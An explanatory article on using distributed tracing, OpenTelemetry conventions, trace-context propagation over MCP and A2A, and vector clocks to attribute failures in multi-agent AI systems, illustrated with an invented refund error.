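# Distributed tracing and blame attribution for failures in multi-model AI systems

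## What is a distributed trace, and what is a multi-model AI system?

Distributed tracing is a method for recording what happens to a request as it passes through many separate programs, often on many machines. Each program records what it did for the request and when, and tracing software joins these records into a trace. Engineers developed the method in the 2000s to find the slow and faulty parts of large web services. Developers now also apply it to AI products.

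In a multi-model AI system, several language models, or several agents built on them, handle parts of one task. Failure attribution means identifying which part of the system caused a wrong answer or action. The cause may be a model, an instruction, a stored document, ordinary software or another company's service. A trace is the usual place to start, although engineers designed traces mainly to show where a system spends its time.

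### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, known as a tool call. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. The tool may be a web search, a database query, a payment service or another agent.

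The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It holds the prompts, routing, memory, retries and connections to tools. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its harness together. When an agent fails, either part may be at fault. For example, if the harness cuts a document short before the model receives it, the agent's answer may be wrong, and a better model may not fix it.

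Many systems put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of the others. It splits up the task, delegates the pieces and assembles the results. Anthropic's research feature, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, works this way. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan to memory, then creates subagents that search in parallel. The subagents return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether it needs more. Finally, a separate agent matches claims to sources.

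Delegation can also cause failures. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers treated this as a fault in the delegation and taught the lead agent to write fuller instructions. One could also blame the first subagent for guessing what the instruction meant instead of asking.

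The models can come from different companies. In Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery, as Microsoft explains in *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 March 2026. An error in the finished report could have come from the draft, the review, or a source that neither model questioned.

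These systems are hard to debug because the same request can take a different path each time. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025) measured this at IBM Research by running a calculator built from agents five times on each of 50 problems. On purely numerical expressions, accuracy did not vary between runs, but the number of model calls had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 45%. On problems written in ordinary language, accuracy also varied, with a coefficient of variation of 19%. The exact figures matter little because this is a toy system from early 2025. But the variation means that rerunning a failed request may not reproduce the failure, so an engineer who wants to know what happened needs a record of the run that failed.

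Moshkovich and colleagues also surveyed 38 practitioners, and 77% reported trouble diagnosing root causes. The sample is small and most respondents worked in research departments, but the finding fits what happened at Anthropic. Users complained that the research agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not see why. The agents might have used bad search queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. The engineers could diagnose such failures only after they added tracing to the live product.

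### Why web services needed tracing

When an application runs as one program on one machine, a programmer can usually find a fault by reading that program's log. Large websites lost this convenience when they split their applications into many small services, now called microservices, that each have their own team and call one another over a network.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), from Google, is the best-known early account of tracing at this scale. It starts with the example of a single web search. The front end may send the query to hundreds of servers, each holding a piece of the index, and to other systems that check spelling, pick advertisements or look for images and news. Thousands of machines may take part. If the results page is slow, an engineer who knows only the total time cannot tell which service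 is at fault. The engineer may not know which services took part, since teams add and change them from week to week, and nobody is an expert on how all of them work internally. A service may also be slow only because an unrelated application is using it heavily at that moment. According to Sigelman and colleagues, even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about the cause of poor performance.

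Dapper, Google's tracing system, records which pieces of work belong to which request. When a request arrives, Dapper gives it a trace ID, which is effectively a random 64-bit number. Each piece of work done for the request becomes a span, with its own ID and the ID of the span that started it. When one program calls another, the shared library that makes the call also sends the trace ID and the current span's ID. Every machine writes its spans to a local file, a background process collects the files, and the IDs are enough to reassemble the spans into a tree. Because nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries for such calls, the Dapper team could put the tracing code in those libraries and leave most applications unchanged. Other researchers had tried to work without IDs by inferring from timing which messages belonged together, but this kind of statistical inference needs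 more data and is less precise.

Two of Dapper's design choices are less suitable for tracing agents. The first production version recorded only about one request in 1,024, because tracing every request in a web search cluster raised the average response time by about 16%. Sigelman and colleagues defend the sampling by arguing that any notable pattern in a busy service will appear thousands of times. That argument works for slow searches, but an investigator can study a single wrong payment only if the system happened to record that request. Dapper also left out message contents for privacy and security, unless a developer chose to add them. An investigator can detect a slow database without reading the messages, but an agent's mistake is often found only in their contents.

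Today's common standard is OpenTelemetry, a set of open-source conventions and software for producing this kind of data. It began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts much of the software behind cloud services, moved it to "graduated" status, the foundation's top maturity level, on 21 May 2026, according to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). It appeals to companies because they can change analysis tools without rewriting the code that produces the data.

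OpenTelemetry covers metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number measured over time, such as failed payments per minute. A log is a series of time-stamped messages that a program writes as it runs. A trace joins the records of one request across all the programs that worked on it.

### What a trace contains

The vocabulary has changed little since Dapper. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span represents one unit of work. It has a name, start and end times, its own ID, the trace ID, and the ID of its parent (the span under which it ran). A span without a parent is the root span and normally covers the whole request. Developers can attach to a span attributes, which are labelled values such as a customer number, and events, which mark single moments within it.

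Each span also has a status, which can be Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. Ok means that a developer has explicitly marked the span as successful. A trace in which every status is Unset therefore counts as error-free, even if nobody checked whether the results were right.

The word "trace" has a second meaning among people who build agents. Anthropic, for example, uses it as a synonym for "transcript", the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its outputs, reasoning and tool calls. An OpenTelemetry trace is a set of timed operations, possibly from dozens of programs, and may contain none of the text that the models read or wrote.

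In ordinary software, a trace shows how long each part took, which operations ended in an error, and which program called which. The team that rebuilt part of Google's ad review system used Dapper throughout, and estimated that it had cut the system's response times by two orders of magnitude. Among other things, the traces helped the team find calls that ran one after another unnecessarily, often in code that other teams had written.

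But a trace does not by itself prove a cause. The line from parent to child means only that one operation started another, and the fault may lie elsewhere. Sigelman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A request may be slow only because other requests were ahead of it in a queue, and those belong to other traces. Or a storage system may save up several requests and write them to disk together, in which case the trace of one request includes the whole write and the traces of the others include none of it. In both cases the timings are accurate, but an engineer who blamed the slowest span would be wrong.

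### A refund that goes wrong

A small invented case shows what changes when the programs are agents. An online shop owes a customer a refund of 10% on a €400 order, which comes to €40. The shop's system handles the request as follows:

1. A planner, the orchestrator of this system, asks a policy agent what rate applies.
2. The policy agent reads an outdated note in its memory and reports 20%.
3. The planner computes 20% of €400, which is €80.
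4. A verifier checks the arithmetic and approves it.
5. A payment agent, run by another company, pays the customer €80.

The trace might look like this, with invented timings:

```
planner: handle refund request             6.0 s   Unset   (root span)
├── 1  planner: ask policy agent           2.1 s   Unset
│      └── 2  policy agent: look up rate   2.0 s   Unset
├── 3  planner: compute refund             0.9 s   Unset
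├── 4  verifier: check arithmetic          1.1 s   Unset
└── 5  payment agent: make payment         1.7 s   Unset   (other company)
```

An engineer can see from this tree that the request took six seconds, that looking up the rate was the slowest part, and that the verifier ran before the payment. If the complaint were that refunds take too long, the engineer would know to start with the rate lookup. But the complaint is that the shop paid €40 too much, and all six spans count as successes, so their statuses don't show where the mistake happened.

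None of the statuses is false. The memory lookup returned a note, the planner multiplied correctly, the verifier was right that 20% of €400 is €80, and the payment went through. A developer could have made the software mark a span as an Error whenever a refund breaks the shop's rules, but that check would need the correct rate, and every agent in this run was using the wrong one.

Comparing the agents' statements with the state of the world would not help either, because it catches a different kind of failure. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the refund case, the payment agent's statement is accurate, since it reports €80 and €80 has left the account. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares the payment with the shop's current policy, which is not in the trace.

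The shape of the tree doesn't help much either, because it records which operation started which and the order in which they ran, but not which information influenced a later step. Steps 2 and 5 sit on separate branches with no line between them, even though the figure from the old note determined the payment amount.

The shop's trace may end at the payment request and lack even the payment agent's span, the last line of the drawing. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* allows a trace to cross process, network and security boundaries, so that span can in principle join the shop's other five. This requires the planner to send the trace ID with the payment request, the other company's software to keep the ID, and that company to share its span.

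## How does a trace follow a request from one agent to another?

Dapper's shared libraries passed the trace ID and the current span's ID along with each call, a technique engineers call context propagation. Tracing vendors used to send these IDs in their own formats, so a trace often stopped where one vendor's software met another's. *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets a common format. It adds a line named `traceparent` to a web request's headers, which are the labelled lines sent before its content.

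### The traceparent value

In the refund example, the planner first asks the policy agent for the rate. Its request would include a header like this one, with invented IDs:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e09b2d45f4a86913e5b20c7fa6d18-b7204e9a61cd35f0-01
```

Hyphens separate four fields. All are in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four bits.

- `00` is the version of the format.
- `7c1e…6d18` is the trace ID. It has 128 bits, twice as many as Dapper's, and stays the same in every request made for this refund.
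- `b720…35f0` is the parent ID, meaning the ID of the caller's current span. Here that is span 1, in which the planner asks the policy agent.
- `01` holds the flags. This version of the format defines only one, the sampled flag. A value of `01` means that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace, and `00` means that it did not.

The planner created the trace ID itself, because the customer's request arrived without a `traceparent`. The policy agent's software reads the header, gives its own work a new span ID and stores `b720…` as the parent. When the planner later calls the payment agent, it sends the same trace ID, but the parent ID is now that of the root span. If the payment agent then called a bank, it would put its own span's ID in that field. The six spans come out like this:

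| Span | Span ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Planner: handle refund request (root) | a3f1… | none |
| 1. Planner: ask policy agent | b720… | a3f1… |
| 2. Policy agent: look up rate | c95d… | b720… |
| 3. Planner: compute refund | d08b… | a3f1… |
| 4. Verifier: check arithmetic | e46a… | a3f1… |
| 5. Payment agent: make payment | f2b7… | a3f1… |

The header carries only IDs. Each program sends its spans to whatever storage its owner uses, so span 5 goes to the payment company's storage and stays there unless the company shares it. Even if it doesn't share the span, the shop's engineers can quote the ID `7c1e…` in a support request, and the payment company can look up what its agent did.

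The payment company may also not have recorded the request. W3C treats the sampled flag as a recommendation because the caller may have a bug, abuse the flag, or handle far less traffic than the service it calls. If each company decides independently which requests to record, the trace can be missing spans. For example, if the shop discards span 1 but the policy agent's software keeps span 2, span 2 will point to a missing parent.

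Some services deliberately ignore the incoming ID and start a new trace. One reason is privacy, since a shared trace ID lets an outside service link several requests, although W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and asks vendors to keep such restarts rare. The security risk is more credible, because anyone who can call a public service can send it any `traceparent`. An attacker could set the sampled flag on a flood of requests to run up the service's tracing bill, or reuse one trace ID so that unrelated requests land in the same trace. A payment company therefore has a decent reason to distrust IDs from outside. An investigator should also be careful with them, since a trace ID does not prove who sent a request.

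A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries in vendors' own formats. The shop and the payment company can therefore use different tracing products, and each product can store its own data about its position in the trace.

### A common vocabulary for agent spans

`traceparent` lets the planner's software and the policy agent's software join their spans in one trace, but an engineer also needs to know what each span describes. If one team labels a model call "llm_request" and another labels it "completion", a search for one label would miss the other team's calls. OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names, called semantic conventions, for databases, web requests and other common operations, and now for generative AI.

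The three most useful operations for agents are `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the first as a call to an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, for which `chat` is the usual operation, and `execute_tool` is for tool calls. With these names, spans 1 and 2 of the refund trace would look like this, and the steps inside the policy agent would become visible:

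```
1  invoke_agent policy-agent           planner's record of the call
└── 2  invoke_agent policy-agent       policy agent's record of its own work
       ├── chat example-model          model requests the stored note
       ├── execute_tool read_memory    harness fetches the note
       └── chat example-model          model reports 20%
```

There are two `invoke_agent` spans because the convention uses a "client" span for a call to an agent in another process and an "internal" span for an agent that runs inside the program recording it. OpenTelemetry has since split these into two definitions and added `invoke_workflow` for a larger job made of several steps. The client span matters most when the two agents belong to different companies. If the planner's software records one for its call to the payment agent, the shop will know when it sent the request, how long the answer took and whether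 an error came back, even if the payment company shares nothing.

Each span then has attributes. The main ones for the policy agent could be:

| Attribute | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | policy-agent | Which agent ran |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2026-11-03 | Which version of it |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv-5518 | The session that the messages belong to |
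| `gen_ai.request.model` | example-model | The model that the harness asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | example-model-0914 | The model that answered |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1840 | Amount of text the model received |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 12 | Amount of text the model produced |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

The requested model and the responding model are separate attributes because a general model name can lead to different versions over time. In OpenTelemetry's example, `gpt-4-0613` answers a request for `gpt-4`. If refunds start going wrong on a Tuesday and the responding model changed on the Monday, the engineer can investigate that change, which the requested name alone would not show. Token counts can also suggest a cause. If a policy document normally takes up 9,000 tokens and the failed run shows 1,840, the harness may have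 cut it short.

The `gen_ai.provider.name` attribute, which records the model's provider, can be wrong. Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so the recording software may fill in "openai" when another company's model produced the answer. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests also checking the model names and the server's address. Investigators should make these checks before blaming a provider for a failure.

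Most of these attributes are also optional in practice. For an agent call, the convention always requires only the operation and the provider. It requires the agent's name, version and conversation ID when they are available, and recommends the responding model and token counts. Message text is not recorded unless a developer opts in.

Somebody has to write the code that produces these spans for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work. The project has been testing a team of agents that inspects a framework, proposes a plan and writes the code, which engineers then review. Some platforms now produce traces themselves. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's did so in a public beta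 from October.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not yet stable, on the best evidence available, although some web pages say they are. OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection in 2026. Its notice on the old page, *Moved*, directs readers to a new repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that the move took effect in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The new repository marks the generative AI conventions as "Development", the stage before release candidate and stable, and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

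Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, says instead that the conventions became stable in June 2026. The move happened that month, so Shah may have mistaken it for stabilization. Shah's account is hard to rely on because it also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, while the database company Greptime (2026) says version 1.37 had already replaced that attribute with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

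OpenObserve, another vendor, takes a middle position and says that stability varies by section. This is partly right, since a few attributes on the agent page, such as `error.type` and `server.address`, are labeled "Stable", but they come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. Every attribute on that page that begins with `gen_ai` is labeled "Development".

The label matters because attribute names can change after a system is already working. The Taiwanese security writer Fngi (2026) warns in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* that a dashboard which filters on an old name may lose part of its data after a software update, with no error message. This risk is especially high in multi-model systems. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tracing code uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones as an option, so two agents in one trace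 can follow the rules and still record the provider under different names. An engineer who searches for one name would then find only one of the agents.

### Passing context through MCP

W3C defined `traceparent` for web requests. Other protocols needed their own way to carry trace context, including MCP, which connects agents to tools and data sources. If the policy agent's memory is behind an MCP server, the agent has to send the trace context with the tool call so that the server's spans join the refund trace.

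HTTP headers can't always carry the trace context, because some MCP connections don't use HTTP. An agent can start a tool server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives each program. This connection has no headers, and it stays open for many calls, several of which may be in progress at once. If the agent sent a single `traceparent` when it opened the connection, every later call would get the same parent, and the engineer could not tell which model request had led to which lookup.

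Even when MCP runs over HTTP, the trace header belongs to the web request that carries the MCP message. A gateway might read the message and forward it in a new request without copying the headers. Trace context inside the message is more likely to get through.

MCP messages have a field for such extra information, `_meta`. The policy agent's tool call could look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
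  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_memory",
    "arguments": { "topic": "refund rate" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e09b2d45f4a86913e5b20c7fa6d18-9b3c57d1e2f40a68-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The trace ID stays the same, and the parent ID is now the `execute_tool` span's ID. The server reads the value and makes its own span a child of the `execute_tool` span.

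Some developers were already putting trace context in `_meta` informally when SEP-414, a finalized Model Context Protocol proposal, documented the practice. The proposal fixes three key names: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Keys in `_meta` normally start with a domain name to prevent clashes, but the proposal exempts these three so that programs can find each other's values. If one developer wrote `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break.

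The names are part of the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts the protocol. The same specification deprecates MCP's own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry. It also fits the per-message approach. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* that the July revision makes the core of the protocol stateless, so a server cannot rely on a remembered session to identify which trace a call belongs to.

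SEP-414 specifies the names and formats to use when a program sends trace context in `_meta`, but doesn't require programs to send it. A tool server can ignore the field and still comply, but its work will then be missing from the trace.

The third key, `baggage`, holds small pieces of data that the developer chooses, such as the name of an experiment. AAIF warns that this data tends to travel further than people expect. A value that the shop attaches for its own use can reach the tool server and then any service that server calls, so `baggage` should not contain prompts, customer text or passwords.

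### Passing context through A2A

A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, is the protocol for sending a task from one agent to another. An agent's developer publishes an agent card, a small structured file that lists what the agent can do and the address where it accepts tasks. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives messages and finished files in return. Siddharth and colleagues report that the protocol has reached version 1.0.

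A2A normally runs over HTTP, so the simplest method is to add a `traceparent` header to the request that sends the task. The receiving agent's software then makes its first span a child of the sender's span, as in the refund example. When the receiving agent passes part of the work to a third agent, it sends the header again with its own span ID.

This is enough for a task that finishes within one web request, but an A2A task can take much longer. The sender may have to ask for the result later, or the receiver may report back through a separate web request. These later requests have their own headers, and they start new traces unless the software on each side has saved the original context. The task's ID is more durable because both agents need it to refer to the task, so it helps to record it as an attribute on every span that concerns the task.

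### Where the chain breaks

The simplest failure is a dropped header, which breaks the trace. The monitoring vendor Dynatrace expects `traceparent` to be safe from this because tracing tools and network software recognise it as a standard. That seems too optimistic for a system that crosses several companies, since a single security proxy will remove the header if it isn't on the proxy's list of permitted headers. A proxy that passes the header on unchanged keeps the trace intact, but its own work will not appear there.

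Dropped headers are hard to notice because nothing reports an error. Under W3C's rules, software that receives a request without a `traceparent` creates a new trace ID. If a proxy between the shop and the payment company removes the header, the shop gets a trace with five spans and the payment company gets another with one, and both look complete. An engineer who opens the shop's trace sees a refund that ends after the arithmetic check and cannot tell from the trace alone whether a payment followed.

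Queues cause a different problem, because one operation can handle messages from many traces. If the shop queues approved refunds for a payment program to process at night, the planner must store the `traceparent` with each message, since there is no direct request to carry it. Even then, the program may handle 200 refunds in one operation. That operation belongs to 200 traces, but a span can have only one parent. If the developer picked one refund as the parent, the other 199 traces would not include the payment.

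A session that lasts for days can be a single trace, or each user message can start a new one. A single trace may grow to many thousands of spans, and its root span stays open for the whole session. Tracing software normally sends a span to storage only when the operation ends, so if the agent crashes on the third day, the root span never arrives. Separate traces are easy to read, but a customer's complaint on Monday and the refund on Tuesday are then in different traces, connected only by the conversation ID.

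An agent can also lose the trace when it starts another program from the command line, as coding agents often do. The new program receives no headers, but it inherits environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to every new program. OpenTelemetry has a method for carrying the context in these variables and asked developers in 2026 to help stabilise the method.

The last common break occurs when agents don't send trace context in the first place. Siddharth and colleagues built a system at IBM Software that lets an engineer ask in plain language for charts and cost analyses of a company's computer systems. An orchestrator divides the request among five specialised agents and sends them tasks over A2A. The team's tracing software, which builds on OpenTelemetry, records each agent's model calls and tool calls, and the team uses the records to connect a wrong answer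 to the call that produced it. But each agent writes its own log, and the agents don't pass trace context to one another. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues write that sending the context over A2A "would make this direct".

In one workflow from the paper, a user asks for a cost analysis with charts and advice on savings. The orchestrator splits up the question. One agent finds out how each data source is organised, a second maps the sources to each other, and a third writes the queries. A fourth draws the charts, a fifth recommends which records to stop keeping, and the orchestrator combines the results. If a chart shows the wrong costs, the mistake could have come from any of these steps. To find it, the engineer would have to search several logs and match entries by time or by the text of the request, which becomes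 unreliable when two users ask similar questions within the same minute. Some entries may also be missing, because the paper lists five agents that start the tracing software and the one that finds out how the data sources are organised is not among them.

These were specialists building a tool for people who monitor computer systems, and they used the A2A protocol throughout. Companies that combine agents from several suppliers will often start from a worse position.

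### Joining the pieces again

For queues and long sessions, OpenTelemetry offers span links, which are references from one span to another, possibly in a different trace. A span has at most one parent but can have many links, so the nightly payment program could record one span for the whole batch, with 200 links, one to each refund that requested a payment. Similarly, the first span of Tuesday's trace can link to the last span of Monday's.

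AAIF recommends links for subagents too. Each subagent gets its own trace, and the orchestrator records a link to that trace when it starts the subagent. This keeps the orchestrator's trace short enough to read, and engineers can use it as an index, opening a subagent's trace only when the evidence points to that subagent. However, searching for one trace ID no longer returns everything that happened for the request, so a person or a tool has to follow the links.

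A span link needs the same trace ID and span ID as a parent reference. It is useful when the receiving agent has the trace context but a parent–child relation doesn't fit. It can't connect the spans if a proxy removed the header that carried those IDs.

The usual remedy in that case is an application-level correlation ID, an identifier in the application's own data. The shop could give the refund the number R-20418, include it in the payment request as the payment reference, and require every agent to record it as an attribute on its spans and in its logs. A proxy that removes unknown headers won't remove the number, because it is part of the request's content. The number also works for a company that has no tracing software, as long as it keeps ordinary payment records. In IBM's system, the orchestrator could create one such ID for each user request and put it in every A2A task, and a single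 search would then find the matching entries in all the logs.

Every company in the chain will store the number, so it should be meaningless to outsiders, unlike a customer's name or email address. If the planner retries the payment request, both attempts will have the number R-20418, so the engineer needs another attribute to tell them apart.

A correlation ID also gives the engineer less information than a trace. It shows which records belong to the same refund, but not which operation started which. The engineer has to work out the order from timestamps, and can get it wrong because the clocks of two companies can differ by more than the time between two steps.

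## How can a log show what influenced what?

Timestamps from different companies' clocks don't reliably show the order of events, but computer scientists worked out decades ago how to order events without clocks. Their method also shows which earlier events could have influenced a given event, such as the €80 payment.

### Happened-before and vector clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered a set of processes, meaning separate programs that communicate by sending messages. The paper defines a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

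1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

Information moves only forward within a process or inside a message, so if no chain of these moves leads from event A to event B, A cannot have affected B. If such a chain exists, A "happened before" B, which Lamport points out also means that A could have causally affected B. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, even if one took place several seconds earlier by wall-clock time.

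Lamport tracks the relation by giving each process a counter that goes up with every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, but many events also have lower numbers than events they did not influence.

Vector clocks remove this ambiguity by having each process keep a list of counters, one for every process in the system, all starting at zero. A process adds one to its own counter at every event, including sending or receiving a message, and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any counter that is lower than the corresponding one in the message to match it. Several researchers invented vector clocks independently in the 1980s, according to *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* (Schwarz and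 Mattern, 1992).

Without the verifier, the refund example has three processes. Suppose the policy agent loads a corrected note just after answering the planner.

| Event | Planner's count | Policy agent's count | Payment agent's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Planner asks for the rate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Policy agent receives the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Policy agent reads the old note | 1 | 2 | 0 |
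| D. Policy agent answers 20% | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| E. Policy agent loads the corrected note | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| F. Planner receives 20% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| G. Planner computes €80 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H. Planner requests the payment | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| I. Payment agent receives the request | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| J. Payment agent pays €80 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

One event happened before another if none of its counts is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. Event C has the counts 1, 2, 0 and event J has 4, 3, 2, so C happened before J and the old note could have influenced the payment. Event E has the counts 1, 4, 0. Its second count is higher than J's and its first is lower, so the two events are concurrent and the corrected note cannot have influenced the payment.

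An engineer with only timestamps might see a correction at 10:00:03 and a payment at 10:00:05, and conclude that the shop had ignored its own correction. Lamport's single counters would not help, because they would also place the correction (5) before the payment (9).

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes the same problem in a team of coding agents. A testing agent reports that a change has passed its tests, then finds a failure. Another agent, the committer, decides to merge the change before the message about the failure reaches it. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure message comes before the merge, so the committer appears to have ignored a warning it had not received.

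Bollig added vector clocks to ZipperGen, a framework for building agent workflows, so that an agent's decision rule uses only the results that have reached that agent. In the code-review example, which has four participants, the clocks and the results sent with them add 1.2 kilobytes to each message, and each event takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to process. The added data grows with the number of agents, and in a separate test it rose from 1.1 kilobytes per message with two participants to 17.0 with 32. This overhead is still small compared with a model call that takes seconds.

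The agents don't have to send these lists if nobody needs them during the run. Schwarz and Mattern describe how to compute them afterwards from a log in which every receipt points to the matching send. This suits a system that spans several companies, since each company only has to record which message it received.

### Possible influence and actual cause

Schwarz and Mattern stress that the relation shows only potential causes. Everything a process does counts as a possible cause of everything it does later. If the planner had wished the customer a good morning before asking for the rate, the greeting would also count as a possible cause of the payment. Vector clocks are therefore more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them.

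A log can rule out an event as an influence only if it covers every route that information can take. Schwarz and Mattern assume that processes share no memory, but agents often do, such as a store of notes or a common folder. If one agent writes a note and another reads it, and the log records neither action, the two agents' work will look concurrent even though one influenced the other. Treating the store as a process fixes this, because a write then counts as a message to the store and a read as a message from it.

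Showing that an event caused a failure is especially hard when the process is a language model. In ordinary code, a programmer can see that a refund equals the rate times the order total and depends on nothing else. With a model, any part of the output may depend on any part of the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. For an agent, the window usually holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. If a run has 50 steps and every result stays in the window, each step may depend on all the steps before it. That makes 1,225 possible links, compared with 49 in a simple chain, so a graph of them rules out almost no earlier step as a cause.

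*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between using an item, such as a note, and depending on it. A step uses a note if the harness supplied it, and depends on the note if the step would have turned out differently without it. The harness can log use, but dependence is always an inference, and testing it takes an experiment such as rerunning the step without the note.

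Asking a model what influenced its output is unreliable. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. They propose labelling each link in a graph as recorded by the software, inferred afterwards, or declared by the agent. These labels seem well worth adding, because the three kinds of link otherwise look the same in a diagram.

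The graph is much sparser where one agent hands work to another. The payment agent received an amount and an account, so the old note could affect it only through the €80 figure. Separate agents that exchange short messages can therefore be easier to investigate than one agent with a very long context, as long as someone records the messages.

### The call tree and the dependency graph

Unlike the call tree, a data-dependency graph has arrows that run from each piece of information to whatever used it. Suppose that the policy agent wrote the outdated note on 2 September, during a sale with a 20% refund offer, and that the faulty refund took place on 10 November. The main path through the graph is:

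```
Trace 41d0…, 2 September
    policy agent writes note N-77: "refund rate 20%"
        ↓
Trace 7c1e…, 10 November
    policy agent reads N-77 and answers 20%
        ↓
    planner computes 20% of €400 = €80
        ↓
    payment agent pays €80
```

The path from the payment to the note leads outside the refund trace, `7c1e…`. No search within that trace could find the step where the note was written, because that step happened ten weeks earlier under another trace ID.

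Outdated memories are a recognised problem in agent systems. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026), a position paper from IBM, gives the example of a stale memory record at step 3 that shows up as a failure at step 18. The paper notes that OpenTelemetry spans do not record how fresh a memory is, and it calls for tools that can trace each output back through the memories behind it.

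To draw such a graph, software needs a causal log, which records the earlier events and data that could have influenced each event. It adds four kinds of record to an ordinary trace:

| Addition | In the refund example | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Message and document IDs | The policy agent's answer is message M-31, and the note is N-77 | Which answer the planner received, and which note the policy agent read |
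| Content hashes | The policy agent and the planner each record a hash of M-31 | Whether the text changed on the way |
| Memory writes and reads, with dates | Trace `41d0…` wrote N-77 on 2 September, and trace `7c1e…` read it on 10 November | How old the note was, and which run produced it |
| Links between sending and receiving | The planner's receipt of M-31 points to the policy agent's sending of it | What had reached the planner before it acted |

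A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different hash, so two companies can check that they handled the same message without showing each other its contents. But a hash can't match a text to its paraphrase. It also gives little privacy to a very short message, since anyone can compute the hashes of "10%", "15%" and "20%" and compare them with the one in the log.

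Memory records need a version as well as an ID. If the store overwrites N-77 whenever the policy changes, an engineer who looks it up in December will find the corrected text and may wonder how the policy agent got the rate wrong.

With these records, the engineer can work backwards from the payment to the run that wrote the note. Working forwards from the note is just as useful, because a search for every run that read N-77 after the sale ended would find the other customers whose refunds may be wrong.

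### Recording the links and testing them

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records several of these links. It produces OpenTelemetry spans for an existing team of agents. A developer marks a few points in the code, such as where a phase starts or a message is sent. For each message between agents, the tool can record the sender, the receiver, a message ID, a short preview and a hash. It also sends the trace context with the message, so the record of receiving it can link back to the record of sending it.

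The developer can also inject faults at the same marked points by delaying, dropping or shortening a message, making a tool time out, or returning a malformed answer from a model. The affected span stays in its normal place in the trace, with a label describing the fault, so the run is easy to compare with a normal one. Fault injection supplies some of the evidence that a log lacks, because the developer changes one thing and sees what follows.

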